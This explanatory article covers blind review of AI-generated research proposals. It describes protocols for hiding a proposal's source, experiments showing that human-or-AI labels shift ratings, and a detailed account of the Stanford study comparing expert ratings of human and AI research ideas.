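# Blind review of AI-generated proposals by human reviewers

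## What it means to hide a proposal's source from its reviewers

A proposal is a plan that reviewers judge before anyone has done the work. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a research proposal as a document that specifies a project's goal, method, resources and timeline. A design proposal does the same for a product that hasn't been built. Without results, a reviewer has to estimate most of what matters, such as whether the idea is new and whether it will work, and these estimates are easy to sway.

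A proposal's source is the person, AI system, or combination of the two that produced it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proposals that experts take seriously, and a reviewer who knows that one of them wrote a plan may score it lower or higher for that reason alone. The label effect is the change in score that comes from telling a reviewer the source while keeping the text the same. The standard defence against it is source-blind review, in which the organisers do not tell reviewers the source of the proposals they score.

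A proposal's "source" can mean where its wording came from or where its ideas came from, and the two can differ. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some working with an AI system and some with humans only. Every proposal had human authors, so the useful question was how the team had arrived at the idea. To train a classifier on that question, they had GPT-4.1 write 2,000 descriptions of research methods, half based on the method in a real human paper and half on the research question alone. The same model worded all of them, so only the origin of the reasoning differed. Human ideas with AI-edited wording are also common. Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT to correct the grammar in their human-written plans and, reasonably, still counted them as human.

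### Double-blind review and the Turing test

Double-blind peer review hides which person wrote a text. In NASA's version, called dual-anonymous review (NASA, 2023), proposers do not know who sits on the panel, and panel members do not learn who the proposers are until they have evaluated the scientific merit. The aim is to reduce unconscious bias for or against particular people and institutions.

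Source-blind review uses the same method as double-blind review, but the source is harder to hide than an author's identity. Removing the name from a proposal hides its author fairly well when dozens of people in the field could have written it. A reviewer guessing whether a human or a machine wrote it, however, has only two options, and any sentence could be evidence. A panel can therefore meet the usual standard for double-blind review and still know which proposals a machine wrote.

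In a Turing test, by contrast, the judge has to identify the source. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), a student researcher read 120 introductions to research papers, half of them originals and half written by the AI model Claude, and rated each on a scale from "sure it is human" to "sure it is AI". The student did not know how many were AI-generated, or that they came in pairs, and got 108 right. The blinding was careful, but the student was not asked to judge the quality of the introductions. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) collects similar studies, in which people often do much worse. In one, by Fiedler and Döpke, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI-generated academic excerpts and 64% of the human ones.

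Whether reviewers can identify a proposal's source can be unrelated to how they judge its quality. Their failure to recognize an AI-written proposal doesn't show that it is good, and they may still score it fairly if they do recognize it. In Liu and colleagues' study, human reviewers guessed the source well above chance, yet gave human- and AI-written plans almost the same average score.

### What exactly the reviewers do not know

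Reviewers can be blind to several different facts, most obviously which items are AI-written. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) mixed ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers with ideas from a language-model system, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing which were which.

Reviewers can also be told that proposals are AI-generated without being told which system wrote each one. In *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026), the 12 reviewers compared proposals from seven methods, with the method names removed and the order shuffled. They knew when they agreed to take part that all of the proposals were machine-generated. This protects against favouritism towards one system, but a reviewer's general opinion of AI could still raise or lower all seven scores.

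Hiding a proposal's source can also mean hiding the share of proposals written by AI. Liu and colleagues did not tell reviewers the ratio, which was 24 AI-written plans to 8 human ones. A reviewer who knows the ratio can use the plans already classified to classify the rest. People will do this even with a ratio they have made up. For example, one reviewer labelled a plan as AI because they had "already selected two humans".

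The hardest thing to hide is that some of the proposals are AI-written. Reviewers who don't suspect this have no reason to look for signs of AI, which is useful if the aim is to reproduce ordinary review. But informed consent favors telling them, and a study that asks reviewers to guess the source reveals that AI is involved. Liu and colleagues' reviewers had to decide "human or AI" before they scored each plan, so they must all have known that AI had written some of them.

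### Other people who may need to be blind

When a study also carries out the proposals, hiding their source from the people who do the work matters as much as hiding it from the reviewers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to turn into a finished project. The work took 103 hours on average. Researchers who knew that their idea came from a language model might put in less effort or quietly repair its faults, and either would distort the comparison. The organisers therefore hid the source from these researchers and, later, from the reviewers of the finished projects.

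A chair who knows a proposal's source can reveal it unintentionally through the way they steer the discussion. *Why is the Proposal Review process not dual-anonymous?*, from the DKIST solar telescope in Hawaii, describes a first round in which the technical and scientific reviewers worked without the names of the investigators or their PhD advisers, while chairs had a different rule. Whether this difference matters depends on how much the chair says.

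Analysts choose which projects to exclude and which comparisons to run, so their knowledge of a proposal's source can affect the result even after scoring ends. Hiding the source from them is awkward in a small team, where the analyst may also have prepared the proposals. Preregistration, publicly recording the design and hypotheses in advance, is a partial substitute, and Si and colleagues used it in the 2025 study. Reviewers can also have overlapping roles. All four of Liu and colleagues' human reviewers co-wrote the paper.

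### A typical protocol

The steps for hiding a proposal's source differ slightly from study to study. Most of the steps below appear in Si and colleagues' 2024 study, and each blocks one way that something other than quality could affect the score.

The organisers start by giving every writer, human or machine, the same brief and template. Otherwise, reviewers might reward whichever side had included more detail. Si and colleagues' template, inspired by guidelines for grant submissions, had seven fields, from the title and problem statement to a fallback plan in case the method failed, and all writers saw the same worked example. Liu and colleagues set a tighter brief of one page and no more than five steps, with a starting title, background and goal written by a human expert. Every plan for a given project pursued the same human idea, so the scores compare skill at planning but not at having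 ideas. Even with a shared template, proposals can differ in length. In Si and colleagues' study, the human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI system's 1,186.

Next, the organisers match the topics. Language models might otherwise pick safer subjects than people do, and if reviewers found those subjects dull, the study would be measuring taste in topics. Si and colleagues let each human writer choose from seven topics and had the AI system produce an idea on the same one. Chen and colleagues' student proposals were not matched this way. Only one of their 20 research questions had proposals from both human-only and AI-assisted teams, so a gap in scores between the two groups could easily come from the questions.

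Removing names and metadata is the step most influenced by astronomy. STScI, the Space Telescope Science Institute, asks proposers to leave out names and affiliations, avoid phrases such as "our analysis", and cite their own past papers as if someone else had written them. For cases its instructions do not cover, NASA (2024) tells proposers to anonymise the document that the panel reads and put whatever this removes into a separate file on the team's expertise and resources. AI-written proposals come with their own identifying details, and *Evolving Idea Graphs* reports that its reviewers could not see details such as method names, run-time metadata and generation logs. A reviewer may also recognise a colleague's project with no name on it, so there is good reason to keep ideas away from reviewers at the writer's own institution, as Si and colleagues did.

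Style normalisation means rewriting all the proposals into one tone and format, usually with a language model, while trying to keep the content. Si and colleagues worried that humans would write more engagingly and informally than AI. They allowed the model to change only wording and formatting, and forbade it to drop examples or rename datasets. The one exception was that the model had to update any mention of Claude or LLaMA to the latest version, presumably because an outdated version number can reveal a proposal's source. That would be a case of source leakage, the term for anything left in a blinded proposal that lets a reader infer its source better than chance.

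Rewriting can also damage an idea, so the first author checked every human proposal to make sure its content had survived. Liu and colleagues edited more cautiously, asking ChatGPT to fix typos and grammar in the human plans with minimal changes and leaving the AI plans as they were. Heavier editing removes more of the writer's habits, but reviewers are then not quite judging what the human wrote.

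The organisers then randomise the order of the proposals and who reviews them. Some reviewers are harsher than others, and if the harsh ones happened to get most of the human proposals, the AI system would look better than it is. Si and colleagues let reviewers name two preferred topics, assigned ideas at random within those, and gave everyone at least one human and one AI idea so that they could compare the two sources within a single reviewer's scores. Organisers shuffle the order because the first few proposals can set the standard for the rest.

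A form that defines the points on each scale helps reviewers mean the same thing by the same number. Si and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10 on novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness and excitement, plus an overall score, each with a written justification. Reviewers also had to promise not to use AI tools, so that the scores would reflect only human judgment. *Evolving Idea Graphs* required reviewers to rank all seven proposals after scoring them, and told them not to reward length for its own sake. Each proposal needs several reviewers because blinding removes a bias but doesn't reduce ordinary disagreement. Reviewer agreement, which is how often two reviewers independently judging the same proposals prefer the same one, measures that disagreement.

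Reviewers should guess each proposal's source only after they have scored it. The guesses measure how well the blinding worked, but asking for them earlier encourages reviewers to form a theory about the author and let it influence their scores. Liu and colleagues had their human reviewers guess first. They tried the safer order only with AI reviewers and found no significant change, so the effect on people is unknown. Si and colleagues instead gave the guessing task to expert judges in a separate small test. This keeps the question out of the main review, but it doesn't show whether reviewers gave lower scores to proposals whose source they suspected.

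Unblinding comes last, once nobody can change the scores. It may only involve an analyst matching scores to sources. In real funding decisions it can be a stage of the review, because reviewers can't answer some questions without knowing the source. NASA panels, for example, evaluate the science first and then check that the team has the expertise and resources to do it. Staged disclosure applies the same arrangement to AI-written work. Reviewers score proposals blind and learn the source at a fixed later step.

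### Three "blind" studies from 2026

Few studies take all of these steps, and the word "blind" does not specify which ones they took. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to rate 20 finished papers, rather than proposals, on detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal images. Their AI system wrote five and humans wrote 15. To hide the source, the organisers stripped the original templates, fonts and layouts from the human papers and kept the core content, which left the prose unchanged. Some of the experts may well have recognised the human papers, because the organisers had favoured highly cited ones and every expert had more than five years' experience of publishing on AI in healthcare.

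In *More Than Can Be Said* (Yu and Qiu, 2026), two professors scored 26 shuffled proposals on cancer prognosis without knowing which of two AI systems had produced each one. Some came from Yu and Qiu's system, InciteResearch, and the others from a language model working from a prompt. The professors' scores agreed well, at 0.748 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the paper uses them mainly to check the scores of two AI judges, and it bases its headline comparison on the AI judges' scores. Because none of the proposals were written by humans, neither set of scores shows how AI proposals compare with human ones.

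In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) hid which workflow (the sequence of steps an AI system follows to arrive at a plan) had produced each proposal. Six experts each rated five anonymised proposals, one per workflow. Removing the names was sensible because the workflows included well-known products such as Google's Co-Scientist, and a reviewer might expect more from a famous system. Co-Scientist and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, and a simpler workflow that critiques and revises its own drafts averaged 2.17. But each average rests on six ratings, and the paper is unclear about how many proposals were rated. It reports five in total, but also gives separate scores for every workflow in each of five subject areas. If there were only five, each workflow was judged on a single proposal, and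 even with the names hidden, the scores cannot show whether a workflow is good or just produced one lucky plan.

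## How scores change when reviewers are told the source

Blinding is worthwhile only if knowing the source changes scores. Experimenters test this by giving people the same text and varying what they tell them about its source. Some tell one group the truth and another group nothing. Others swap the labels on AI and human text, which isolates the label's effect but requires deceiving people. Most of these experiments use adverts, stories or news, and only a few involve judgements similar to a reviewer's.

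### Research abstracts

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 readers with a background in machine learning, most with a doctorate or equivalent, to rate abstracts from 150 papers that predate ChatGPT's release. Each abstract had three versions: the original, a rewrite of it by the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the model wrote from the rest of the paper. Thirty-six readers knew which version they were reading, and the other 33 had to guess. They rated abstracts from −2 to 2 on 18 statements, such as "The abstract uses clear language", and Akpinar and colleagues combined the ratings into five scores.

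Every version scored higher on all five when readers knew its source. Two of the five were trust and clarity:

| Version of the abstract | Trust, guessing | Trust, informed | Clarity, guessing | Clarity, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| AI-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself builds trust, but the AI-generated abstracts gained least from it on all five scores. On trust, they fell from first place to last even though their score did not drop. Someone who needs a ranking would see this as the label hurting the AI abstracts. The evidence for either interpretation is thin, because each average rests on about 35 ratings and the paper reports no direct test of the difference between readers who were told the source and readers who guessed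 it.

The guessing group also differs from an ordinary blind panel because its members had to guess where each abstract came from. Their comments often looked for clues in tone and grammar, while the informed readers wrote more about missing results. Some of the informed readers' gain in scores may therefore come from not having to guess, and blind reviewers without that task might have scored the abstracts higher than this group did.

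In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, but they varied what the writers knew and kept the reviewers blind. They asked 297 people with a computer science background to edit three abstracts each. Some edited the original abstracts of published papers, others edited versions by GPT-4o, and about half of each group knew the source. Then 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared the 891 edited abstracts with the published originals. Three reviewers voted on each edited abstract, and writers could earn a $15 bonus for winning at least two votes.

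Writers who knew that a human had written the abstract they were editing changed 248 characters on average, compared with 310 for writers who didn't know the source. For AI-generated abstracts, the averages were 211 and 245, a difference that could be due to chance. Blind reviewers accepted about 73% of the edited human abstracts whether or not the writer knew the source. They accepted 77.3% of the edited AI-generated abstracts when the writer knew the source and 70.6% when the writer didn't, a suggestive difference that isn't significant by the usual standard (p = 0.081).

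None of this measures how a label changes a reviewer's score, but it is relevant to the people who carry out a proposal. Si and colleagues hid the source from those people in case they quietly fixed an AI idea's faults. In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, the label made people more reluctant to edit human-written abstracts, and there was no sign that it made them edit AI-written ones more. That result may not apply to carrying out a research idea, which takes weeks, while editing an abstract takes minutes.

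### Blind, partly informed and informed raters

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, separated reviewers' knowledge that AI wrote some of the texts from their knowledge that it wrote a particular one. Ten professionals from a large consulting firm and ChatGPT-4 wrote short adverts for five products and messages for five campaigns, such as one for recycling. The professionals and ChatGPT-4 each wrote some texts alone. For others, a professional finished an AI draft or the AI finished a professional's draft.

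The 1,203 raters came from an online panel, and each saw only one of these four kinds of text. A third were told nothing about who wrote the texts. Another third were told that the texts came from experts, ChatGPT-4 or a mixture, but not which source each text came from. The rest knew exactly how each text was produced. Each combination of text type and disclosure level had roughly 100 raters.

Blind raters preferred the AI's work, giving it 5.29 out of 7 for satisfaction against 4.93 for the experts'. Knowing that an expert had written a text raised its satisfaction score by 0.09 points and the price raters would pay for it by about 20%. Knowing that the AI had written a text had no detectable effect on either. The expert label therefore narrowed the AI's lead without reversing it. A bonus for human entries hurts AI entries as much as an equal penalty would when they compete for a fixed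 number of places, but not when reviewers judge each entry against an absolute standard.

The partly informed raters are the closest to a typical source-blind panel, whose members know that AI wrote some of the proposals. Their scores were no higher than the blind raters', and their average satisfaction with the experts' texts was slightly lower (4.80 against 4.93). Zhang and Gosline take this as evidence that the human bonus is real favouritism, because these raters had also heard how distinguished the experts were and did not give higher scores. That argument is only partly convincing, because a rater who may be reading ChatGPT's work has less reason to be impressed than one who knows that a leading firm's expert wrote the text. "Human" was a prestigious label here, and it might raise scores less for a proposal by an unknown student.

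### Trust in the person who used AI

The most widely reported evidence of a penalty concerns trust in people who use AI rather than ratings of texts. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The Transparency Dilemma* that disclosing AI use makes others trust the user less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives examples in which trust fell by 16%, 18% and 20%. Schilke and Reimann found a penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and a larger one when a third party exposed the AI use. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

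They attribute the fall in trust to a loss of legitimacy. People expect a professor to do the grading and a designer to do the designing, and the disclosure shows that this expectation was not met. A reviewer could react the same way to a scientist who let an AI write a grant application. That reaction might reasonably affect a judgement about whether the team is reliable, but it should not affect the score for the idea. People can separate these judgements, at least sometimes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Böhm and colleagues in which readers thought an adviser less competent when they learned it was an AI, but rated the advice just as highly. A 16% to 20% fall in trust is therefore a poor guide to how a proposal's score would change.

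### Ordinary readers of stories and news

The largest set of label experiments uses creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that people rate writing lower when they believe an AI wrote it or helped write it, apparently because it seems less authentic. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of that work, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Fourteen of the experiments found a significant penalty, and the average was 6.2%, or 0.24 standard deviations.

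Even a small scoring penalty can substantially lower a proposal's chance of acceptance when selection is competitive. Suppose a funder accepts the top 20% of proposals, scores follow a bell curve, and only a few proposals carry an AI label. A penalty of 0.24 standard deviations would cut the acceptance rate of labelled proposals from 20% to about 14%, even if they were as good as the rest.

Readers also favour text labelled as human in experiments that swap the labels. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), online workers made 16,200 judgements between human and AI versions of summaries, rephrased encyclopedia paragraphs and persuasive texts. Some workers saw true labels, some saw false ones and some saw none. Workers favoured whichever text carried the human label by more than 30%. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), Haverals and Martin gave 556 people passages by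 the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, and again found a bias towards the human label. This bias can't be a response to quality, because it followed the label even when the label was false.

Some experiments find that naming the source has little or no effect. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a very short story with a human label, an AI label or no author line, and the labels made no difference to average ratings. But with about 85 readers per group, the experiment would miss a penalty of 0.24 standard deviations roughly two times in three, so it is weak evidence against an effect of that size.

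The effect of an AI label also depends on what people are rating. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a representative sample of UK adults, whereas most earlier studies relied on volunteers from online panels. The label made an article seem less accurate but had few other effects.

### No label experiment on research proposals

There appears to be no published experiment in which experts score the same research proposals with and without a label giving the source. For finished papers, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues surveyed the literature in November 2026 for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) and knew of no test of whether a statement about AI use, on its own, changes a human reviewer's rating. The nearest experiment they cite, by Chae and colleagues, used AI judges, whose ratings shifted when they were told that a research proposal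 was their own work or another model's. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes an analysis of real applications to two US funders, but the analysis compared applications with more and less AI use and did not test the effect of a label.

Source-blind studies such as Si and colleagues' can't show how scores change when reviewers are told the source, because none of their reviewers are told. Adding an informed group would be simple but expensive, since it would mean recruiting twice as many reviewers and telling half of them the true source of each proposal.

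Until somebody does this, the case for blinding proposals depends on evidence from other settings. The penalty for fiction is probably not the same size for proposals, because it seems to depend on authenticity, which matters in a short story and hardly at all in a plan for a cancer trial. Expert reviewers also know the subject and usually have to justify their scores, so they have more to go on than the label. But a reviewer who can't check whether a method will work may rely on whatever clue is available, including the label. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

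The basic finding that a label can change the score of an identical text, usually in favor of the text labeled as human, does transfer. It is enough to justify blinding as a precaution, but not a correction such as adding 6% to the score of every proposal with an AI label.

### Can an AI label raise a score?

Blinding would be just as necessary if reviewers were too generous to AI. Evidence of such generosity is sparser, and most of it concerns work that people and AI produced together. When Akpinar and colleagues showed readers all three versions of an abstract side by side, 55% of those who were told the sources chose the human abstract that an AI had edited. Readers who didn't know the sources had no clear favourite. The informed readers seem to have taken the label to mean a researcher's content with a machine's polish.

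Zhang and Gosline's results hint at the same pattern. When ChatGPT-4 had finished a human draft, informed raters scored the text 0.08 points higher than blind raters did, close to the 0.09-point increase for text by human experts. The 0.08-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12) and may be chance, but it makes the contrast between human experts' text and everything else less sharp than the paper's title suggests.

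An average can also hide opposite reactions. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend stories labelled as AI, but no more willing to recommend those labelled as human. Scientists' reactions vary at least as much. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) emailed more than 100,000 scientists asking them to rate AI-generated ideas. Some who strongly disliked AI sent inappropriate messages, while enthusiasts sent praise and offers to collaborate.

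Such reactions might cancel out over thousands of reviewers, but they won't reliably do so on a panel of three, where a proposal's fate could depend on whether it drew an enthusiast or a sceptic. Nobody would notice, because reviewers already disagree so much. Bao and colleagues estimated reviewer agreement from 26,731 conference submissions at 61%, compared with 50% for coin flips. Their method compares scores from different people for each paper, so two reviewers reading the same pair would probably agree somewhat more often, but they would still disagree often enough to mask a label effect.

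### The study of 6,749 scientists

Bao and colleagues' study is by far the largest in which scientists have judged AI-generated research ideas, and it wasn't blind. They started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and enough background to understand it, and the organisers discarded material that gave away the paper's own hypotheses. Then 26 language models, none newer than 2025, proposed their own hypotheses. Each author received five of these and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also rated how likely they were to pursue each one. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

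The survey's introduction described the hypotheses as AI-generated and warned that some might be intentionally weak. A later page said that some might be rephrased from the scientist's own paper, but the rating page asked scientists to evaluate a "hypothesis generated by AI". The scientists had just reread their own hypotheses to check that the organisers had extracted them correctly, but they did not score those on the same scales.

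This design works well for comparing one AI idea with another. All five ideas carried the same label, so a scientist who marks down everything from an AI still reveals which of the five they prefer. Bao and colleagues found that the probability of being true counted more than twice as much as novelty or feasibility in scientists' willingness to pursue an idea, and that scientists favoured ideas resembling their own. The label may have influenced even these results, since people who expect AI to make things up could put extra weight on whether an idea is true. Another main finding, that the models proposed that something has no effect even less often than scientists do, comes from analysing the text of the hypotheses and doesn't depend on the ratings.

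Average ratings came out near the middle of the scale. Every scientist saw the source label, so there is no way to tell whether the same ideas would have scored higher or lower without it. The ratings also can't be used to compare the quality of AI and human ideas, because nobody rated any human ideas.

Comparisons between groups of scientists have the same problem. Social scientists rated the quality of AI ideas lowest, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the models' weakness in fields with competing interpretations, but social scientists might also react more strongly to the label. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the ideas, although they rated their quality no differently, and Bao and colleagues attribute this to dislike. But senior scientists usually have enough research of their own planned, and they might be just as unwilling to pursue a human stranger's idea.

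Only 6% of the 112,101 scientists invited took part. They resembled those who didn't in age, publications, citations and past use of AI in research. But these measures don't capture whether a person likes AI, which is the trait most likely to affect both the decision to answer and the reaction to the label.

This would have been the best label experiment available if the organisers had left the source out of the invitation and survey for a random half of the scientists. The difference between the two halves would then have measured the label effect on thousands of experts, each judging ideas in their own field.

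## The Stanford study of human and AI research ideas

Si and colleagues' 2024 study became the model for blind comparisons of human and AI research ideas, and papers on the subject still cite it. In its best-known result, expert reviewers who didn't know the source of the ideas rated an AI system's as more novel than those of human researchers. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2024. By the time Chenglei Si, the first author, discussed the study that October in *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI had released a newer model, o1, which the team hadn't tested. The scores don't show what AI can do today. The protocol is more relevant today than the scores, and any similar study will have to deal with its weak points.

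All the ideas were about prompting, which means improving a language model's output by changing the instructions it receives. Si and colleagues took seven topics from conferences' calls for papers: bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. They accept that the results could differ in other fields. Prompting research needs little computing hardware, which mattered because they wanted researchers to carry out some of the ideas later. In that follow-up, they found that human ideas did better than AI ideas on many measures.

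The AI system's topics matched those the 49 human writers chose, so each side had 11 ideas on factuality, ten on multilingual tasks, four on mathematics and so on. The writers, most of them PhD students, had ten days, spent 5.5 hours on average and promised not to use AI tools. They earned $300 each, with another $1,000 for the five whose ideas scored best. The organisers rejected a fiftieth idea because it essentially paraphrased an existing paper's abstract.

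The shared template and worked example probably made the proposals look alike even before anyone rewrote them. The example summarises a published method, Chain-of-Verification, and lists the language models to test it on. One of the human proposals, "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers", contains almost the same list, including the version of GPT-3.5 given in brackets.

### How the AI system produced its ideas

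The AI system relied on generating many ideas for each topic. Claude first searched an index of academic papers, collected up to 120 and ranked them by relevance and interest. It then wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas, working from six sample ideas and, half the time, from ten of the papers it had found. The prompt also listed the titles of earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

The model still repeated earlier ideas. Si and colleagues measured the similarity of each idea to the earlier ones and discarded any that scored above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic, or 5%, remained. Duplicates became more common as the model generated more ideas, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off.

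The true share of distinct ideas may be lower than 5%. The paper counted "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" as different ideas because their similarity was 0.77. But the low share may not be due to a fixed limit of the model. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that a narrow topic might contain only so many ideas, and that the team had used a very simple method to prevent repetition.

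The system expanded the surviving seeds into full proposals, removed about 1% that failed checks for novelty and feasibility, and ranked the rest. Claude was bad at predicting review scores directly but better at choosing between two proposals. When the team converted conference submissions into proposals and paired an accepted one with a rejected one, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The system therefore compared ideas in pairs over five rounds, giving each idea a point for every win and pairing ideas with similar point totals.

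Reviewers saw ideas from three sets of 49. The human writers wrote one set, and another contained the AI ideas that Claude had ranked highest. For the last set, Si read the AI system's ideas and picked the best ones. The two AI sets share 17 or 18 ideas (the paper gives both numbers), so reviewers judged about 130 different ideas.

### Rewriting every idea into one style

The team had to normalise the writing style because the original human ideas were easy to spot. According to Si, some had ungrammatical sentences and others had a chatty tone. The team ran every idea, human or AI, through a language model with the same prompt, which appears in full in Appendix D of the paper.

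The prompt presents each text as a student's idea, which the model must edit to match the template. Many instructions concern layout, such as numbered sections, nested bullet points and no stray blank lines. The fallback plan must become one paragraph, but the proposed method must keep its original form, whether prose or bullets. The model replaces informal wording with vocabulary like the template's. It keeps citations that name an author, but removes bare reference numbers such as "[1]" and rephrases the sentence to read properly without them.

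The ban on changing content protects the ideas but leaves some clues to their source. For example, the model was not allowed to rename methods, so the AI system's grand-sounding names remained. The paper includes two proposals on uncertainty, a human one titled "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers" and an AI one titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". A reviewer who had seen several of each kind might start to classify them by title.

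The prompt didn't equalise length either, and the AI proposals were about 30% longer than the human ones. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which compares ideas from four sources, controls for length by requiring 259 to 330 words for the motivation and 449 to 866 for the method, to match the papers it uses as a standard. It also requires equations in every method section, which goes well beyond style, because whoever adds equations to a proposal that had none is contributing to the idea.

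It is hard to know whether the difference in length favoured the human or the AI proposals in the Stanford study. Longer proposals can look more thorough, but they also give reviewers more to criticise, and reviewers often complained that the AI ideas were vague about implementation despite their length.

### What the reviewers found

The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, with two to four for each idea, and spent about half an hour on each. Most had experience of this kind of work, and 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. The average scores out of 10 were:

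| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by Claude | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

A novelty score of 5 meant that an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. Claude's picks scored 0.80 points higher on average than the human ideas, a clear difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. If you drew one review of each kind at random, the AI idea would have the higher novelty score only a little over 60% of the time, so the score is a poor way to guess the source of any one idea.

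The average overall score was below 6 in each of the three sets of ideas. A 6 meant that an idea was marginally good enough for a major AI conference.

Each idea had several reviews and each reviewer wrote several, which complicates testing whether these gaps could be due to chance. Si and colleagues therefore ran the comparison in three ways: treating each review as a separate data point, averaging the reviews of each idea, and calculating how much higher each reviewer scored AI ideas than human ones. The third method removes the effect of harsh and generous reviewers, and it gave a novelty gap of 0.94 points for Claude's picks. Both AI sets scored significantly higher on novelty in all three tests, even after correction for multiple comparisons. A further statistical model that accounted for reviewers, ideas and topics together gave a gap of 0.76 points for Claude's picks (p = 0.023).

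Si told The Cognitive Revolution that the team had agreed to drop any conclusion that failed even one test. By that rule, the ideas Claude picked beat the human ideas only on novelty. Their lead on excitement was significant when the team treated each review or each reviewer as one data point, but not when it treated each idea as one (p = 0.08). The paper's abstract describes the AI ideas as slightly weaker on feasibility, but that difference was not significant in any of the tests.

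The reviewers' written comments may explain the novelty scores. Reviewers often described human ideas as small changes to known methods, or as known methods applied to a new problem. They found the AI ideas more novel but complained about unsuitable datasets, missing comparisons, unrealistic assumptions and vagueness. For example, one reviewer asked how to compute the weighted sum in a step called "Constellation Formation".

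These faults seem to have lowered the AI ideas' overall scores only a little. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10). A funder that cares whether a project can be finished would need to give feasibility more weight than these reviewers did.

### Reviewer agreement

The reviewers barely agreed on which ideas were good. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups. They used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other group put those ideas on the same side. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, where random scoring would give 50%. Agreement on the same kind of measure was 66.0% for an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference and 71.9% for submissions about language models at ICLR 2024. The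 test is also fairly easy because it leaves out the middle half of the ideas, where reviewers would presumably disagree most.

Si and colleagues think their reviewers agreed with each other less than conference reviewers do because they had no experimental results to assess. That seems likely, though the reviewers also saw shorter texts. Replacing them with AI judges would not have helped, since the best of the five that Si and colleagues tried, based on Claude, agreed with the human scores 53.3% of the time.

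This kind of disagreement mostly makes a real difference between human and AI ideas harder to detect. It doesn't create a false advantage for AI ideas. Every reviewer scored some of each, so a reviewer's quirks should affect both about equally.

It does make the score of any single idea unreliable. Si said in the interview that nine of the ten ideas with the highest overall scores came from the AI system. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the AI system supplied more than 60% of all the ideas, so about six of the top ten would have been AI ideas by chance. With so few reviews of each idea, which ideas made the top ten also depended heavily on who happened to review them.

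Reviewers don't always agree with their own earlier scores either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 57 researchers rated AI-generated ideas in two waves, one of which appeared unchanged in both. That idea's average quality score rose by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is not far short of the novelty gap at Stanford. Drift shouldn't have biased the Stanford comparison, because reviewers had only a week to score both kinds of idea. But it would be a mistake to compare new reviewers' scores for a newer model's ideas with the 4.84 that the human ideas received in 2024. In a fair repeat, the new reviewers would score human ideas alongside the AI-generated ones.

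### Whether the blinding worked

Si and colleagues tested whether style normalisation hid the source of the ideas by asking expert judges to tell the AI ideas from the human ones. The judges were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This is the main evidence that the blinding worked, but the paper reports it in a single sentence, which describes the test as "small-scale" without giving the number of judges or guesses.

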